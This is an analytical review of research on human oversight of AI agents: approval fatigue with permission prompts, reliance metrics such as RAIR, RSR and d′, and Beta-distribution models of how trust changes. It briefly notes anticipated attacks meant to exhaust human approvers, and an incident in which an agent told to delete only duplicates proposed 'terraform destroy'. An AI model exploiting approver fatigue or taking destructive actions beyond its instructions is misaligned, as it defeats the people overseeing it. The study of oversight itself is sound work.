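Anthropic had expected a result like this. In its March 2026 reply to a US government consultation on the security of AI agents, it named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and the AI company Perplexity did the same in its own reply. Researchers at Google DeepMind also anticipate attacks designed to cause this fatigue. The company that ran the test has an interest in promoting its new default, which is a reason to want a replication but doesn't justify dismissing the result. An effect this large would probably still appear if the method were somewhat different, but no independent group appears to have repeated the test.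 Salerno and colleagues write that no earlier study had looked at how developers decide on individual permission requests as they come up.

### Comparison with the older monitoring experiments

In both Anthropic's test and the 1993 monitoring experiment, people who had seen a steady run of harmless events missed the rare one that mattered. Anthropic's result is more worrying because a permission prompt, unlike the gauges in the cockpit simulation, interrupts the user and waits for an answer. Most testers still approved the dangerous command, so requiring a response evidently does not make people evaluate the request.

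*Looks Fine to Me* fits the older pattern less well. In the older experiments, people monitored poorly when the automation stayed the same, and people in the 1993 research who only had to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had one task at a time, and their agent was wrong in four tasks out of six and changed from one task to the next. Given the older findings, they should have been alert, and to some extent they were, since they nearly always did some extra checking. They missed defects mostly because they did not know what to check.

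"Automation complacency" therefore describes Anthropic's testers better than these programmers. A tester who is approving commands without reading them might do better with fewer prompts or a break. A programmer who reruns the supplied example needs to learn which requirement it doesn't test. Telling her to pay more attention won't help much. The programmers already knew the checks were incomplete, but as in the cockpit study, a general warning was not enough.

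### Approving a day's worth of actions

Most people who use agents will not be programmers. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions in one day, which involved email, a trip to the airport and purchases. Eleven of the actions were necessary for the tasks participants had set, and the other seven, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond them.

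One group approved or denied every action. For the second group, a language model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven that overstepped. The third group wrote its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | People | Prompts per person | Overstepping actions blocked |
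|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% |
| Model filtered the actions | 44 | 10 | 53.9% |
| Wrote their own rules | 35 | 10.9 on average | 39.6% |

Yan had set out the analysis in advance, and the result for the rules went against the usual expectation that setting limits beforehand makes people safer. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When later asked, they approved 67% of the overstepping actions, compared with 40% in the group that approved everything by hand. This is partly a selection effect, because people who chose "never" had already removed some of the actions they disliked most. But even with those counted as blocked, 60% of the overstepping actions went ahead. Perhaps writing a rule made participants feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan also assigned the last recruits only to the rules group,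 so the comparison was not fully random.

Participants in the group with the filter saw ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten concerned actions they had not asked for. They refused slightly fewer of these actions than participants without the filter did, whereas they should have refused more if the number of prompts were the main problem. Eighteen prompts may be too few to cause fatigue, so this doesn't contradict the decline that Anthropic reports after 50. It does suggest that cutting the number of prompts will not by itself make people better at judging the ones that remain.

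People in the approve-everything group blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped, over four times the refusal rate of Anthropic's testers. This is weak evidence about which group oversees better, because the tasks differed. In Yan's study, more than a third of the actions overstepped, and every action came with a plain-language description. Participants had also just answered questions about similar examples, and the whole study took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, written as a command, in a long series of ordinary ones.

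The actions were also much milder. Thirty of the 34 people in the approve-everything group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which Yan counts as overstepping but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the rest.

### Faster reviews with the same mistakes

In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) criticize controlled studies of oversight for relying mostly on artificial tasks and indirect measures. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), for instance, participants watched recordings of an agent, and letting the recording run counted as approval, so the data could not distinguish participants who agreed with the agent from those who had stopped paying attention.

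*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, the first of which came closer to ordinary use. Participants worked with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system that operates a web browser and shows the user each step. They could change its plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, ten of 12 completed attempts to calculate the savings from annual aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. One participant, ordering a pizza with side dishes, read in the agent's log that it had put three items in the cart and believed this, although the browser showed only two.

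*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise an agent while it works, because reviewing results cannot reliably catch its errors. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that information about the process can also mislead. Of the three kinds of summary they tested, participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's steps. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent had approached the task reasonably. A summary that listed the task's requirements worked best, although participants felt lost when a display left out the process altogether.

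For the last study, the researchers built an interface that spelled out the requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. Twelve participants are too few to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy. When participants missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right than with the old interface, by 0.85 standard deviations. A company that judged the new design by review times and user confidence would therefore consider it an improvement, even if its staff approved about as many wrong answers as before.

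## Measuring reliance decision by decision

Review times and confidence can mislead, so a measure of reliance has to compare what people accept with what was correct. Researchers have mostly developed such measures for a simpler situation than supervising an agent. In that simpler situation, an AI system gives one piece of advice on one question, such as whether a hotel review is fake, and the person decides whether to follow it.

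### Answer, advice, answer

In the standard design, participants answer each question twice, once on their own and once after seeing the AI's advice. The design comes from studies of human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. Without the first answer, researchers can't tell whether the advice made any difference, as Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*. For example, a participant who calls a review fake after the AI has labelled it fake may have already thought so.

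Researchers set aside the questions on which a person's first answer already matches the AI's advice because, according to *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. In the remaining cases, the person's first answer differs from the AI's advice, so if a question has only two possible answers, either the person or the AI is right.

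Schemmer, Hemmer and Kühl (2022) proposed measuring appropriate reliance along two dimensions. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) turned the proposal into a framework with formulas. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often people adopt correct advice after a wrong first answer, and relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often they keep a correct first answer when the advice is wrong.

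Suppose a developer and an AI disagree on 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The AI is right on 60 and the developer on 40.

| Her first answer | AI's advice | Her final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correct AI reliance | 48 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Correct self-reliance | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | 30 |

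Two older measures, the agreement fraction and the switch fraction, don't take account of who was right. The agreement fraction also includes questions on which she and the AI agreed from the start. If there were another 100 of those and she changed none of her answers, her agreement fraction would rise.

| Measure | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final answers that match the advice ÷ all answers | 178 ÷ 200 = 0.89 |
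| Switch fraction | Switches to the AI's answer ÷ initial disagreements | 78 ÷ 100 = 0.78 |
| RAIR | Switches to correct advice ÷ disagreements in which the AI was right and she was wrong | 48 ÷ 60 = 0.80 |
| RSR | Correct answers kept ÷ disagreements in which she was right and the AI was wrong | 10 ÷ 40 = 0.25 |
| Accuracy after disagreement | Correct final answers ÷ initial disagreements | 58 ÷ 100 = 0.58 |

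Her RAIR of 0.80 is high, but her low RSR means that she gives up three of every four correct answers when the AI contradicts her. Her final accuracy of 0.58 is better than the 0.40 she would get by ignoring the AI, but she would get 0.60, or two more correct answers, by always following its advice instead of weighing it.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together perform better than either does alone, so the developer's reliance is not appropriate by their definition. The 100 questions on which she and the AI agreed don't affect this result, because they add the same number of correct answers to her score, the AI's score and the joint score.

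A published over-reliance rate is hard to interpret without its denominator. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of the field by Raees and Papangelis (2026), defines over-reliance as the share of all initial disagreements in which a person drops a correct answer for a wrong one. By that formula, the developer's rate is 30%, but it is 75% if only the disagreements in which she was right are counted.

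### Why raw agreement misleads

Many companies can see little besides how often their staff accept an AI's output, but a rising acceptance rate does not necessarily mean rising reliance. Agreement can rise with the AI's accuracy even if people ignore its advice completely. Suppose someone answers 70% of two-answer questions correctly without ever looking at the AI's recommendations. If the AI is right 60% of the time, independently of her, they agree on 54% of the questions (both right on 42%, both wrong on 12%). If an update raises the AI's accuracy to 95%, they agree on 68%, even though she still ignores its recommendations.

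Some studies make a related mistake by measuring appropriate reliance without first asking for the person's own answer. They count each correct recommendation she accepts, and each wrong one she rejects, as appropriate reliance. Someone who accepts every recommendation from an AI that is 95% accurate then scores 95% without judging any of them.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) shows that two groups can agree with an AI about equally often but differ in how appropriately they rely on it. In its experiment, 249 people answered logic questions with four possible answers, helped by an AI adviser that was right on four questions out of six. After the first six questions, participants estimated how many they had got right. Those who underestimated their score and those who estimated it correctly had agreed with the AI about equally often (70% and 69%) and had switched to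 its answer about equally often (50% and 53%). But the underestimators had a higher RSR (0.67, compared with 0.41) and higher overall accuracy (72%, compared with 61%).

This doesn't show that modest people judge advice better. A participant counted as an underestimator if her score was higher than her estimate, so people who happened to do well were more likely to end up in that group. Each person also saw only two misleading recommendations in those six questions, which makes an individual RSR very unreliable. The result does show that two groups can agree with an AI equally often but differ a lot in which advice they accept.

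Some of the underestimators then went through a tutorial that showed them their mistakes. On the next six questions, their accuracy fell from 73% to 55%, while their agreement with the AI barely changed, from 68% to 70%. Part of the drop in accuracy was probably due to an unusually good first round. A dashboard that tracked only agreement would not have shown the drop.

### Telling good advice from bad

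RAIR and RSR improve on agreement, but each is hard to interpret alone because a person can reach a perfect RAIR by accepting all advice and a perfect RSR by rejecting it all. Signal detection theory, which models how an observer decides whether a signal is present, separates the ability to tell good advice from bad from a general readiness to accept it.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies the theory to disagreements between a person and an AI. Accepting correct advice is a hit and accepting incorrect advice is a false alarm. With two possible answers, the hit rate H is therefore RAIR, and the false-alarm rate F is 1 − RSR. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), which uses the theory to study when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

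d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.50 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is zero for someone who accepts good and bad advice equally often, and grows as the person gets better at telling them apart. The criterion, c, is negative for someone who accepts advice readily and positive for someone who is reluctant to accept it.

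The developer in the example has a hit rate of 0.80 and a false-alarm rate of 0.75, so her d′ is only 0.17 and her c is −0.76. She accepts most of the advice and can barely tell good advice from bad. Here she is compared with two hypothetical colleagues who face the same 100 disagreements. Both have a d′ of 1, but one is lenient and the other strict.

| Person | RAIR | RSR | d′ | c | Correct answers out of 100 |
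|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer in the example | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.17 | −0.76 | 58 |
| Lenient colleague | 0.93 | 0.31 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 68 |
| Strict colleague | 0.31 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 56 |

The strict colleague judges advice much better than the developer does, but she gets fewer answers right because she rejects so much good advice. She would benefit from being told to trust the AI more. Giving the developer the opposite advice would make her less accurate. If the developer became neutral (c = 0) without getting better at judging advice, her accuracy would fall to about 53%, because the AI is right more often than she is. She needs a way to recognise bad advice, which a warning doesn't provide.

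Accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though they are rarely equally harmful. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) bases the best criterion on the harms and benefits of each outcome. If accepting a bad suggestion does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the strict colleague's mistakes do only about a quarter as much harm as the lenient one's.

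The theory also changes how some published results should be interpreted. Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were fake, with advice that was deliberately wrong half the time. Participants who saw no explanations had an RSR of 72%, which the researchers interpret as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was only 30%. They accepted 29.6% of the correct advice and 28.1% of the incorrect advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.04. They rejected most advice whether or not it was correct, and this explains the high RSR better than an ability to recognise wrong advice.

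For a second group, the system also highlighted the words that had most influenced its advice. These participants accepted 38.9% of the correct advice and 30.6% of the incorrect advice, so the gap widened from 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points. Each of the four rates has a standard error of about three points, so the wider gap could easily be chance. If it were replicated, it would be a real improvement in telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

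Explanations can also raise an appropriate-reliance score without improving people's judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But it found no detectable difference between their effect on acceptance of correct advice and their effect on acceptance of incorrect advice, and participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will raise this kind of score.

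d′ assumes that evidence follows a particular bell-shaped distribution, which a single pair of rates can't test. It can't be calculated for someone with a rate of exactly 0 or 1, which is common when each person sees only two bad recommendations. It also mixes judgement of the advice with self-knowledge, since a person may switch just because she was unsure of her first answer. That self-knowledge still helps her accuracy, but it won't help an overseer who had no answer of her own.

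### Relying too much or on the wrong cases

The developer does worse than the AI alone, which suggests she relies on it too little. But 30 of her 42 mistakes come from accepting bad advice, which suggests she relies on it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, found this contradiction in published experiments and attributed it to the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by whether the advice turned out to be correct.

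Another approach compares the developer's decisions with what a perfectly rational person would have done with the same information. If nothing in that information distinguishes good advice from bad, the rational person follows the AI every time and gets 60 answers right. By this standard, the developer relies on the AI too little, even though most of her mistakes come from accepting bad advice.

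Now suppose she can tell which questions concern software she knows well. The 100 disagreements split evenly between familiar software, where the AI is right in 20 of 50 cases, and unfamiliar software, where it is right in 40 of 50. A rational person keeps her own answer on the familiar questions and follows the AI on the rest. This gives 30 + 40 = 70 correct answers at a switch fraction of 0.50. The developer switches in 78 cases rather than 50, so this time she relies on the AI too much.

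Guo and colleagues then split the lost accuracy in two by calculating the best result possible at the person's actual level of reliance. Someone who must accept advice 78 times would do best to accept it on all 50 unfamiliar questions and 28 familiar ones, for an average of 64.4 correct answers. The developer falls 12 correct answers short of 70, losing 5.6 by accepting too much advice and 6.4 by accepting it on the wrong questions. A rule that made her accept less advice would recover at most the 5.6.

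This is the most convincing account of what "appropriate" should mean, because it doesn't count errors against people who had no way of noticing them. It is also the hardest to use, because a researcher has to know how much the available information reveals about each case. That is feasible with a prepared set of questions but much harder with the decisions a developer makes during a working day.

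### Asking people about trust

A questionnaire takes much less work than these measurements. Schemmer and colleagues asked participants to rate four statements, such as "I think I can trust the AI", on a seven-point scale. The answers to the four were highly consistent with one another but may still predict little about behaviour. Average trust was 4.45 without explanations and 4.40 with them, while RAIR rose from 30% to 39%, so a researcher using only the questionnaire would have concluded that the explanations had no effect.

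Trust scores partly predict reliance. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a scale of trust and willingness to believe the AI also followed its advice more often. The correlation was 0.425, so the scores account for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed the advice. This correlation doesn't show whether they followed the right advice. Participants who used the underlying evidence in their decisions tended to score lower, so a company that tried to maximise trust scores might favour the staff who check the evidence least.

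Scores also depend partly on the person giving them. In a study by He and colleagues, people's general tendency to trust automation strongly influenced their trust in the AI adviser, while the tutorial did not affect that trust. If two overseers' scores differ, the difference may therefore predate their use of the system.

The review by Raees and Papangelis covers 22 experiments published from 2020 to 2025 and counts how many used each measure.

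| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| RAIR | 10 |
| RSR | 9 |
| Agreement fraction | 8 |
| Switch fraction | 8 |
| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Self-rated confidence | 8 |
| Trust in Automation questionnaire | 5 |
| Other ratings of trust | 4 |

Twenty of the 22 studies included some self-reported measure, but only nine are listed as asking about trust. That count seems slightly low, because it leaves out the hotel-review experiment. More importantly, the review included only studies that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour, so it can't show how common behavioural measures are in the field as a whole. According to Raees and Papangelis, researchers in the field have mainly measured trust.

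Over-reliance appears in 13 studies and under-reliance in eight. Researchers who measure only over-reliance will count any change that makes people reject more advice as an improvement, even if much of the rejected advice was good.

Raees and Papangelis conclude that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately, which seems right. Ratings are still useful when circumstances dictate behaviour, such as when an administrator has turned off auto mode for a developer. They can also help explain why someone's behaviour changed. But they can't replace a record of what people accepted and whether it was correct.

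### What changes with agents

Nearly all of this evidence comes from settings unlike the supervision of agents. In 20 of the 22 studies, the participants were novices, mostly paid online workers, and the tasks usually had one correct answer that the researchers knew in advance. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) argues that agreement and switch measures fail even for ordinary chatbots. A chatbot may give arguments for both options or good reasons for a bad recommendation, and its user may accept the reasons but not the recommendation.

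People who use agents usually don't produce their own answer first. A developer who asks for a new feature hasn't already written her own version, so there is no disagreement to count, and RAIR and RSR are undefined. Grigorev's accident is an unusual case that comes close to fitting the design, because he had told the agent to delete only the duplicates and then switched to its plan when it proposed "terraform destroy".

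Requiring overseers to write down their own answer first would restore the measures, but it would remove most of the benefit of having an agent. It would also change the behaviour under study. In experiments cited by He and colleagues, asking people to decide before they saw the advice made them less likely to over-rely on it. The same people may therefore do somewhat better in the standard design than they would at work.

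A comparison group is a more practical option. For data without first answers, *Beyond AI advice* compares people who received advice with people who didn't. If 40% of people get a question right unaided and 70% get it right with correct advice, the share of right answers has risen by 30 points out of a possible 60, which gives a hit rate of 0.50. A company could make a similar comparison by randomly assigning some tasks to people working without the agent. This would measure reliance for the group, but not for any one overseer.

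One approval can also cover many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and the steps are independent, it completes a 20-step job without errors only about 67% of the time. When an overseer approves a job with one bad step, the analyst can count that as one wrong decision or as 19 right decisions and one wrong one. The overseer's accuracy on that job is 0% by the first count and 95% by the second. In a mode that requires no approval, there are no decisions to score.

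Permission prompts for single commands come closest to the older experiments, since approving a safe command can count as a hit and approving a dangerous one as a false alarm. Claude Code users approve about 97% of prompts, and Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the planted dangerous commands. If the testers also approved 97% of ordinary commands, their d′ was about 0.8 and their c about −1.5. These estimates are only a rough illustration because the two approval rates come from different groups of people. They suggest that the testers could somewhat distinguish dangerous commands from ordinary ones, but were so ready to approve that they let most of the dangerous ones through.

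Finally, it may not be clear until later whether a decision was correct. The overseer of a coding agent may learn weeks afterwards that a change she approved was faulty, or never learn it. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend judging reliance by its outcomes, after a delay if necessary, and they count it as over-reliance when someone relies on a model and doesn't get the result they wanted. That definition is too harsh, because an overseer who sensibly leaves clean-ups to an agent that gets 99.5% of them right would count as over-relying about once in every 200 tasks, by bad luck.

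Logs of agents' work still contain several traces of what overseers do.

| Trace | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | The share of requests or results that the overseer approves | Whether she read them, and how many deserved approval |
| Edits | How much she changes the agent's work before using it | How much the changes matter, and whether she checked what she left alone |
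| Interruptions | When she stops or redirects the agent | Whether she caught an error or changed her mind, and whether she was watching the rest of the time |
| Reversals | When she or a colleague undoes work she had accepted | Errors that nobody has found, and whether the work was wrong or the plan changed |

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring edits by how much text changes between the AI's draft and the final version. This can be badly misleading for code, where changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" may fix a serious fault by adding one character, and reformatting a file alters hundreds of lines without fixing anything. They also propose recording how people verify the output. But the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* nearly always checked something and still missed most of the silent defects, so a log of their checks would have overstated how well they verified the code.

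Reversals come closest to showing that an acceptance was a mistake. But they take time to accumulate, so an overseer's latest month will nearly always look better than her earlier ones, even if her judgement is getting worse. To compare months fairly, an analyst has to give each the same waiting period, for example by counting only reversals within 30 days of approval. Researchers who can't wait can use seeded faults, for which they know the right decision in advance.

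None of the four traces measures how much good work an overseer rejects. When she rejects an agent's change and writes her own, usually nobody finds out whether the agent's version would have worked. Logs therefore capture some over-reliance but almost no under-reliance, unless someone keeps the rejected changes and tests a sample.

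## How trust changes with experience

Whether an overseer accepts an agent's work depends partly on what she has seen it do before. For decades, most researchers asked people about their trust only once, usually at the end of an experiment. A single rating can't show whether trust was rising, falling or steady. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, proposed a simple model of how trust changes from one task to the next.

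### Trust as a running score

The model describes a person's trust as a number between 0 (none) and 1 (complete) that follows a Beta distribution, a curve whose shape depends on two parameters, α and β. In effect, α is a tally of good experiences and β a tally of bad ones. Each success adds a fixed weight, w_s, to α, and each failure adds another weight, w_f, to β. Predicted trust is the mean of the distribution:

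predicted trust = α ÷ (α + β)

The starting tallies and the two weights differ from person to person. Guo and Yang estimate them from a person's own early ratings, combined with what is typical of other people.

The model reflects three regularities from earlier experiments. Trust is continuous, meaning that it depends on its previous level, and the tallies preserve this history. People usually react more strongly to failures than to successes, so w_f is usually larger than w_s. Trust also stabilises with repeated use, because each new outcome is a smaller share of a growing total.

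Suppose both tallies start at 2, a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 2.

| Experience so far | α | β | Trust | Trust after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10 successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 100 successes | 102 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The same failure lowers trust by 17 points at the start, by 11 after ten successes and by only two after a hundred.

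Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who controlled four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images, with help from an automated detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust in the detector after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang used the other 38 people's data, that person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for simplified versions of two older models. Guo and Yang did not compare the model with the simple assumption that trust stays at the person's last rating. Most people's ratings levelled off, so that assumption might have predicted them nearly as well.

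Part of the stronger reaction to failure is arithmetic rather than bias. If successes and failures both had a weight of 1, then after ten successes, another success would raise trust by one point and a failure would lower it by six, because the failure is more surprising and therefore more informative. To show that someone overreacts to failures, a researcher has to estimate the two weights, not just compare the rises and falls in trust. Guo and Yang did this and found that failures had the larger weight for most people.

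### Settling on the wrong value

If an agent always succeeds with the same probability r, the starting tallies eventually stop mattering and predicted trust approaches

r·w_s ÷ [r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f]

With the weights in the example, this is 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.20), or about 0.82, for an agent that is right 90% of the time.

| Agent's success rate | Equal weights | Failures count double | Successes count double |
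|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Someone who counts each failure twice ends up with trust eight points too low for the 90% agent, and more experience doesn't correct this. After 100 tasks, her trust is about 0.81 and one more failure lowers it by little more than a point, so it has settled on the wrong value. Someone who counts each success twice settles just as firmly, but trusts the agent too much.

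Trust reaches the right level only if a person gives every success and every failure the same weight, as an ideal Bayesian learner would. Guo and Yang call people who follow their model "Bayesian" and rational, but a person who uses unequal weights can fit the model perfectly and be permanently wrong. Some permission systems keep a similar Beta score for the agent itself, and their results depend on the weights in the same way.

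Comparing a person's trust rating with a system's reliability assumes that a rating of 0.82 means the person expects the system to succeed 82% of the time. People who move a slider between "no trust" and "complete trust" may not have a probability in mind, so a gap between their rating and the system's reliability doesn't prove that they have misjudged it.

### Three types of people

The model predicted some people's ratings much better than others', so Guo and Yang sorted the 39 participants into three groups with k-means clustering, a method that groups people with similar values. The values were the model's prediction error for each person and the average logarithm of that person's trust ratings, which separates out people who almost always report zero trust. The ratings of "Bayesian decision makers" were close to the model's predictions, those of "oscillators" fluctuated widely, and those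 of "disbelievers" were always low.

*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same groups among 45 people who searched 100 simulated houses for threats with advice from a drone. *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) found them again among 130 people who worked with a less reliable system.

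Chung and Yang's participants completed 100 ten-second trials. They used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a crosshair, and they could switch to another screen to look for a person in four drone photos. At the start of each trial, an automated detector announced "Danger" or "Clear". It was right between 62% and 70% of the time, depending on the condition. Participants could accept its answer or check the photos themselves, which took time away from the joystick task. After each trial, they learned whether the detector had been right and rated their trust in it.

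| | Bayesian decision makers | Disbelievers | Oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91 | 25 | 14 |
| Model's average prediction error | 0.057 | 0.064 | 0.243 |
| Trials in which they followed the detector without looking | 42% | 18% | 40% |
| Trials in which they checked the photos | 51% | 78% | 54% |
| Trust after the experiment (out of 5) | 3.18 | 2.26 | 2.88 |
| Total score (out of 1,500) | 1,082 | 963 | 1,087 |

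The disbelievers' checking lowered their total score because the circle drifted while they looked at the photos, and they didn't score significantly better at finding threats. But distrusting the alarms could be reasonable. In the 62% condition, the detector announced "Danger" 44 times and was right eight times (18%), while it announced "Clear" 56 times and was right 54 times (96%). A sensible participant would have checked most of the alarms and few of the all-clears. The Beta model can't represent this because it treats a false alarm and a missed threat as the same kind of failure, a limitation Chung and Yang acknowledge.

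The oscillators relied on the detector about as much as the Bayesian decision makers did, although their trust ratings fluctuated far more. The reliance figures are averages over 100 trials, so they don't show whether the oscillators' reliance also fluctuated.

### Predicting a person's type

Before the experiment, Chung and Yang measured 28 personal characteristics, seven of which differed between the groups. Oscillators scored higher on extraversion, positive mood, intellect (wide interests and imagination) and "masculinity", the questionnaire's term for believing that men and women should have different roles. Disbelievers tended to be more neurotic and to have lower expectations that automation would help them in their work or perform almost perfectly.

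This is weak evidence about any one characteristic. With 28 comparisons, one or two would probably pass the usual 5% threshold by chance alone. Seven passed, so personality may well have some connection with the types. But the smallest p-value was 0.008, and a threshold strict enough to allow for all 28 comparisons would be about 0.002. The results only partly match those of Bhat and colleagues. Both studies linked low expectations of automation to disbelievers and found differences in extraversion, but agreeableness differed between the types in the 2022 study and hardly at all in the 2024 one.

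Chung and Yang then built a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no splits on the seven characteristics, that predicted people's types with 70% accuracy. Labelling everyone a Bayesian decision maker would have been equally accurate, since 91 of the 130 participants were in that group. The tree identified 88% of the disbelievers and all of the oscillators, whom that simple rule would have missed. But since its overall accuracy was only 70%, it must have mislabelled roughly four in ten Bayesian decision makers.

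Even this accuracy is probably inflated, because Chung and Yang chose the seven characteristics using all 130 people, including those on whom they later tested the tree. They describe a test group of 20% of the participants, or 26 people, but 70.0% is not a possible score for 26 people (18 correct answers would be 69.2%). The reported figure may therefore also include people whose data they used to build the tree. A company should not use such a test to decide who may supervise its agents.

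### Trait or poor fit

A trait should persist from one week to the next and from one system to another. Guo and Yang, Bhat and colleagues, and Chung and Yang each classified people from a single session, so their studies can't show that a person whose trust oscillated once would oscillate again. The 2024 study had only 14 oscillators, who differed from the other participants partly in their mood that day.

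The classification also depends on how badly the model fits. In the 2024 study, the average oscillator had fitted weights of only 0.04 for a success and 0.07 for a failure, with starting tallies of 3.8 and 3.5. With these values, predicted trust stays just above 0.5 for all 100 trials, whatever the detector does. The prediction error for oscillators therefore mostly measures how far their ratings strayed from a nearly flat line. Their ratings evidently varied a lot, so the label isn't meaningless, but the error doesn't show what the variation looked like or what caused it.

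Suppose one person rates her trust at 0.75 for 50 trials and at 0.25 for the next 50, while another switches between 0.75 and 0.25 on every trial. A flat prediction of 0.50 gives both an error of 0.25, almost the same as the average oscillator's. Yet the first person changed her rating once, perhaps for a good reason, and the second changed it 99 times. Refitting the model during the session, as Chung and Yang did, would reduce the first person's error somewhat, but the measure still isn't designed to distinguish between these two people.

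People may also respond consistently to something that the model doesn't record. In the house search, participants decided whether to send in an armoured robot, which protected a soldier but took about ten seconds. Bhat and colleagues counted the drone's advice as a success if following it gave a better result than ignoring it, as measured by a formula combining time and the soldier's health. A participant who gave the soldier's health more weight than it had in the formula would have judged some of the advice differently. Her ratings could have followed her own judgements exactly and still have been classed as erratic. The oscillators in this study were also more frustrated than the Bayesian decision makers. Frustration might cause erratic ratings, or it might come from advice that seemed bad by the participant's own standards.

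"Oscillator" is therefore best understood as a description of someone's ratings in one session. To show that oscillating is a trait, researchers would have to test the same people in another session, preferably with a different system, and measure the fluctuation directly.

The label "Bayesian decision maker" has a similar problem. The average fitted values for this group imply that trust started at 0.64, fell by less than half a point after a first failure, and stood at 0.66 after 100 trials. The detector was right about two times in three, so people who started near 0.64 had little to learn. Someone who updated her trust carefully and someone who never changed it would have produced much the same line, and the clustering would have put them in the same group. A few extreme values could distort these averages over 91 people, but they suggest that fitting the model well is weak evidence that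 someone was learning.

### When reliability changes

The Beta model assumes that the system's reliability stays the same. If reliability changes, the stability that trust gains with experience becomes a disadvantage. Suppose an agent has succeeded 100 times in a row when an update makes it fail on every second task. After 20 more tasks, ten of them failures, the person in the example still has a predicted trust of 0.84. A newcomer who saw only those 20 tasks would have a predicted trust of 0.35. Real people might notice the change and revise their opinion much faster than the model does, but there is some evidence that they don't.

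In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, Holland and Neyedli (2025) hired 80 online workers to judge whether images contained more orange or more blue pixels. The task was hard because the split was 51 to 49. An automated assistant recommended an answer. Over six blocks of 50 trials, its reliability rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. Participants learned the correct answer after every trial and rated their trust after every tenth trial.

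By the end, the assistant had been right in 225 of 300 trials for both groups. The Beta model's final prediction depends only on the number of successes and failures, so it is the same for both groups. With the weights in the example, trust in the falling group would drop from 0.96 after the first block to 0.60 at the end, and trust in the rising group would climb from 0.34 to 0.60.

Trust did not change detectably from block to block in either group, and the group that started with the reliable assistant trusted its assistant more throughout. In the last block, this group's assistant was no better than a coin toss, yet the group apparently still trusted it more than the other group trusted an assistant that was always right. Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the assistant's, which suggests that they kept following its advice. The link between their accuracy and the assistant's was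 stronger in the group whose assistant got worse.

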